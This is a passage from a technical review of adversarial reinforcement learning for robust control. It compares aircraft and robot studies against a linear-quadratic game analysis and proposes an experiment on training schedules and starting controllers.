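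In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) used ordinary RARL. A simulated small aircraft had to follow a path in wind while the adversary altered its aerodynamic coefficients. They used flight data to limit the size and speed of these changes. For comparison, they trained other controllers against random changes within the same limits.

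| Training | Iterations | Mean path error | Average maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Adversarial training was the worst choice after 100 iterations and the best after 500, so stopping at 100 iterations would have suggested that RARL harms the controller. Each row has only four controllers, but the result is still fairly clear for the maximum error, since each of the four long adversarial runs had a lower maximum error than all eight random ones.

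The aircraft study's training corresponds to a schedule of short turns in the LQ game, because each player made one PPO update per turn and PPO limits how far an update changes the policy. Short turns usually converge in the LQ game too, but the study did not try longer ones. The adversary's force was also capped instead of penalised, and it mostly operated at the cap, as one would expect without a penalty. Marquis and colleagues do not prove any results about training, and they warn against generalising from their formulation. Their test adversary had trained against a different controller, which made the comparison fair but did not find each controller's worst case.

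### Starting controllers and update schedules

The LQ analysis makes its sharpest predictions about the initial controller and the number of steps per turn. Deep-learning experiments have hardly tested either.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes the classical procedure as training a controller to convergence and then training an adversary to convergence against it. In this order, the scalar system diverges when it starts from K = −4.6. Pinto and colleagues instead started both players from random networks. The two practices differ in much more than robustness, so comparing results across papers would not isolate the effect of robustness.

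*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) starts from a trained walking controller for a four-legged robot. An adversary learned to make the robot fall by pushing its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. The experimenters fine-tuned the controller against those pushes and then trained another adversary, which found a weakness in a direction the first had not used. This resembles the scalar controller's training against a frozen L, but the robot experiment doesn't show the next step, where the controller loses stability.

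*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports one of the few direct comparisons of training schedules, using an adversary that corrupts what the robot senses instead of pushing it. Updating the adversary at every step worked well, and resetting and retraining it every 1,000 to 2,000 steps was slightly more stable. This does not necessarily contradict the warning about training the adversary for too long, because the method also regularises the adversary, and in the LQ game a complete inner loop is safe whenever a best response exists. The paper gives too little detail on this comparison to draw further conclusions.

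Two other methods come closer to the double loop. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) treats one player as leader and the other as follower, and reports better results than its baselines on two tasks. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) do not train an adversary. They estimate the value of each action assuming the worst bounded perturbation at every later step, and use that estimate to improve the controller.

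Nie and colleagues prove that the exact version of their method converges to the optimal policy. Discounting makes each evaluation a contraction, so the controller's value against its optimal adversary always exists. This argument doesn't apply to the LQ game, where costs are unbounded and K = −4.6 has no finite value. The theorem doesn't cover their deep version either, because it finds the perturbation by approximate gradient descent and mixes the robust objective with the ordinary one.

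| Method | Closest LQ quantity | What its authors prove |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto stabilising actions | Certificate P | Stability of every policy, given known bounds |
| DICARL | Bound on the H-infinity norm | A sufficient condition that training does not enforce exactly |
| CoDRA | Disturbance penalty that adapts | No robustness guarantee |
| RACER | Lower state cost for the adversary | Nothing on convergence or robustness |
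| Aircraft RARL | Short turns, with a cap on the disturbance | Nothing on convergence or robustness |
| Nie and colleagues | Best response before each controller step | Convergence of the exact version |

Most of these remedies restrain the adversary, and most of them help, as the LQ analysis would suggest. This is weak evidence for the LQ mechanism, because restraining the adversary should also help if the real problem is noisy gradients, poor value estimates or too many falls. Apart from the tests on linear systems, the experiments mainly compare returns, errors or falls after training. None of them tests whether the adversary had a finite best response when training went wrong.

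### An experiment that would isolate the cause

The experiment should vary whether a best response exists and keep everything else as similar as possible. In the scalar system, K = −4.6 and K = −6 are unusually good starting points because they differ in robustness but hardly at all in ordinary cost. An experimenter could train one network to imitate each gain, give both the same untrained adversary with zero output, and start adversarial training with Rw = 2.0736. A third network could imitate K = −6.6, which is robust but fails under long alternating turns.

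The LQ analysis predicts a different pattern for each schedule:

| Initial gain | Long alternating turns | Adversary to best response, then one small controller step | One small step each, at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | Fails in the adversary's turn | Fails in the adversary's turn | Converges |
| −6.0 | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| −6.6 | Fails in the controller's turn | Converges | Converges |

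There is no obvious reason why noise or weak networks would produce the results in this table. Running each cell with both exact and sampled gradients, on 20 or more seeds, would show how much sampling contributes to them.

As a second check, the experimenter could start from K = −4.6, raise the penalty Rw in small steps, and repeat the adversary's first turn at each value. The adversary should drive the state to infinity when Rw is below about 3.64 and settle when Rw is above it. If the failure rate instead declined smoothly through 3.64, the adversary's strength would matter, but whether a best response exists probably would not.

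The experimenter should log the size of the state and the adversary's penalty as well as the returns, which would be a poor measurement on their own. At regular intervals, they should freeze the controller and train several new adversaries against it, with increasing budgets and longer episodes. The damage should level off if a finite best response exists. If the damage keeps growing with both budget and episode length, there probably isn't one. The slope of the network near x = 0 gives an effective K, whose norm the experimenter can compute directly.

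The next version should use a force cap and a limited motor, as deep adversarial training does. If the cap is 0.8 times the motor's limit, a steady push from rest causes a runaway under K = −4.6 but not under K = −6, so comparing the same two starting controllers still distinguishes robustness from ordinary performance.

An experiment on a pendulum would then test whether the result holds under nonlinear dynamics. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computes worst-case disturbances from a model instead of learning them, and reports that the trained value network agrees with the computed values. For a pendulum with four state variables, such a calculation could show whether a learned adversary had missed a stronger attack, but it would be much harder for a walker with 17.

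If training failed equally often from robust and non-robust starts, the LQ mechanism would be a poor explanation for instability in neural networks, and it would make more sense to study value estimates and sampling first. If training failed only in the predicted conditions, it would be worth measuring a controller's robustness before adding an adversary, and shortening the adversary's turns when robustness is low.
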